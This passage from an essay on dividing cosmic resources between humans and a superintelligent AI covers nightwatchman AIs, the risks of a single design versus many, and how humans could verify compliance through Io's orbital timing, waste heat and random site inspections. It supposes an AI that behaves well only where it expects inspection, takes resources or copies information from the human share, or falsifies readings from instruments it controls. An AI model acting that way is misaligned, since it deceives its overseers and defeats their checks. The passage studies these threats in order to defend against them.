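Forethought concedes that whoever writes the rules for the first probes may fix them for a very long time, and that a bad rule would be extremely hard to correct. It also concedes that the nightwatchmen might have to monitor every large factory in every star system to detect forbidden weapons and launches, which many people would see as a loss of freedom and privacy. Forethought would probably oppose the idea unless people could get strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow list.

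A flaw shared by all the nightwatchmen could also expose every colony at once. Using many different designs would avoid that, but would make it more likely that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. If every colony uses the same design, that is also the chance that they all lose their guard. With a thousand independent designs, the chance that at least one fails is about one in a thousand, but a failure would most likely expose only a thousandth of the colonies. The thousand designs seem clearly better for protecting property, because the humans could bear losing a small part of their share. One very carefully tested design may be safer for weapons that could destroy the universe, since a single failure might be fatal.

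The humans would still rely on one superintelligence to protect them from others. But they could concentrate on checking the nightwatchman's design before the first launch, with help from many competing AIs, instead of watching billions of galaxies afterwards. Forethought would delay the probes until people had thought carefully about the rules. Galaxies pass out of reach so slowly that people would lose little by waiting, but everyone would have to wait, including any AI that would gain by leaving early.

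### What humans could check for themselves

A human share is easier to defend if people can tell when somebody takes part of it, which is easier with physical shares than with some promises about welfare. If the AI promises humans half of Jupiter, they can check whether half of Jupiter is still there. If it promises to make them as well off as its resources allow, they can check whether people are healthy and fed, but not how much better off the AI could have made them.

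They could do so with a telescope and a clock. If Jupiter slowly lost mass, its gravity would weaken, and its moons would drift outward and take longer to orbit. Each moon's orbital period would be proportional to 1/M², where M is the planet's mass. Io now takes about 42.5 hours to orbit Jupiter. If Jupiter lost 1 percent of its mass, each orbit would take about 50 minutes longer. A loss of only a millionth would add about a third of a second per orbit, putting Io about a minute further behind its current schedule every year. Astronomers would have to allow for tides and the pull of the other moons, but they know a good deal about both.

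Collecting sunlight is hard to hide too. Machines that absorb it eventually release the energy, mostly as heat, and telescopes can detect the glow. For smaller things, humans could inspect sites at random, so that the AI couldn't predict which sites they would visit and behave well only there. If the AI cheated at 1 percent of a very large number of sites, inspecting 300 would give humans a 95 percent chance of visiting at least one where it had cheated, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

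Even at the right site, inspectors can miss a loss they don't know how to recognize. The party that received uranium without its uranium-235 in 1930 could have inspected every ton and found nothing wrong. Some resources also move across boundaries on their own. Oil and gas flow through porous rock, so a well on one side can drain a reservoir that lies partly under the other side, and the owner there may see no trespass. Humans who own half of a territory would need a separate rule for resources that move across the boundary.

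An AI could also take information from the humans' share without removing anything physical. For example, it could scan a forest on human land, learn the structure of every useful molecule there, and make those molecules elsewhere. This would be a breach only if the agreement covers information, and humans who had never thought of this use might not have included information in the agreement.

Activities on the AI's own half are harder still to check. Forethought points out that, from space, computers running one kind of mind plausibly look much the same as computers running another. Humans could measure how much energy a distant machine used but might not be able to tell whether it was simulating people, planning an attack or doing mathematics. Under a simple division, they would not need to know unless something on the AI's side threatened theirs. They would also need to know if the agreement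 banned certain weapons or made the AI's share depend on how it treated the minds it created.

Even the simple checks fail if the AI builds the instruments. An AI that controlled the telescopes could report that Io was on time, and people could not check this without a telescope of their own. They would need equipment they could build, repair and understand without the AI's help, and they would have to pay people to keep using it through long periods when nothing was wrong.
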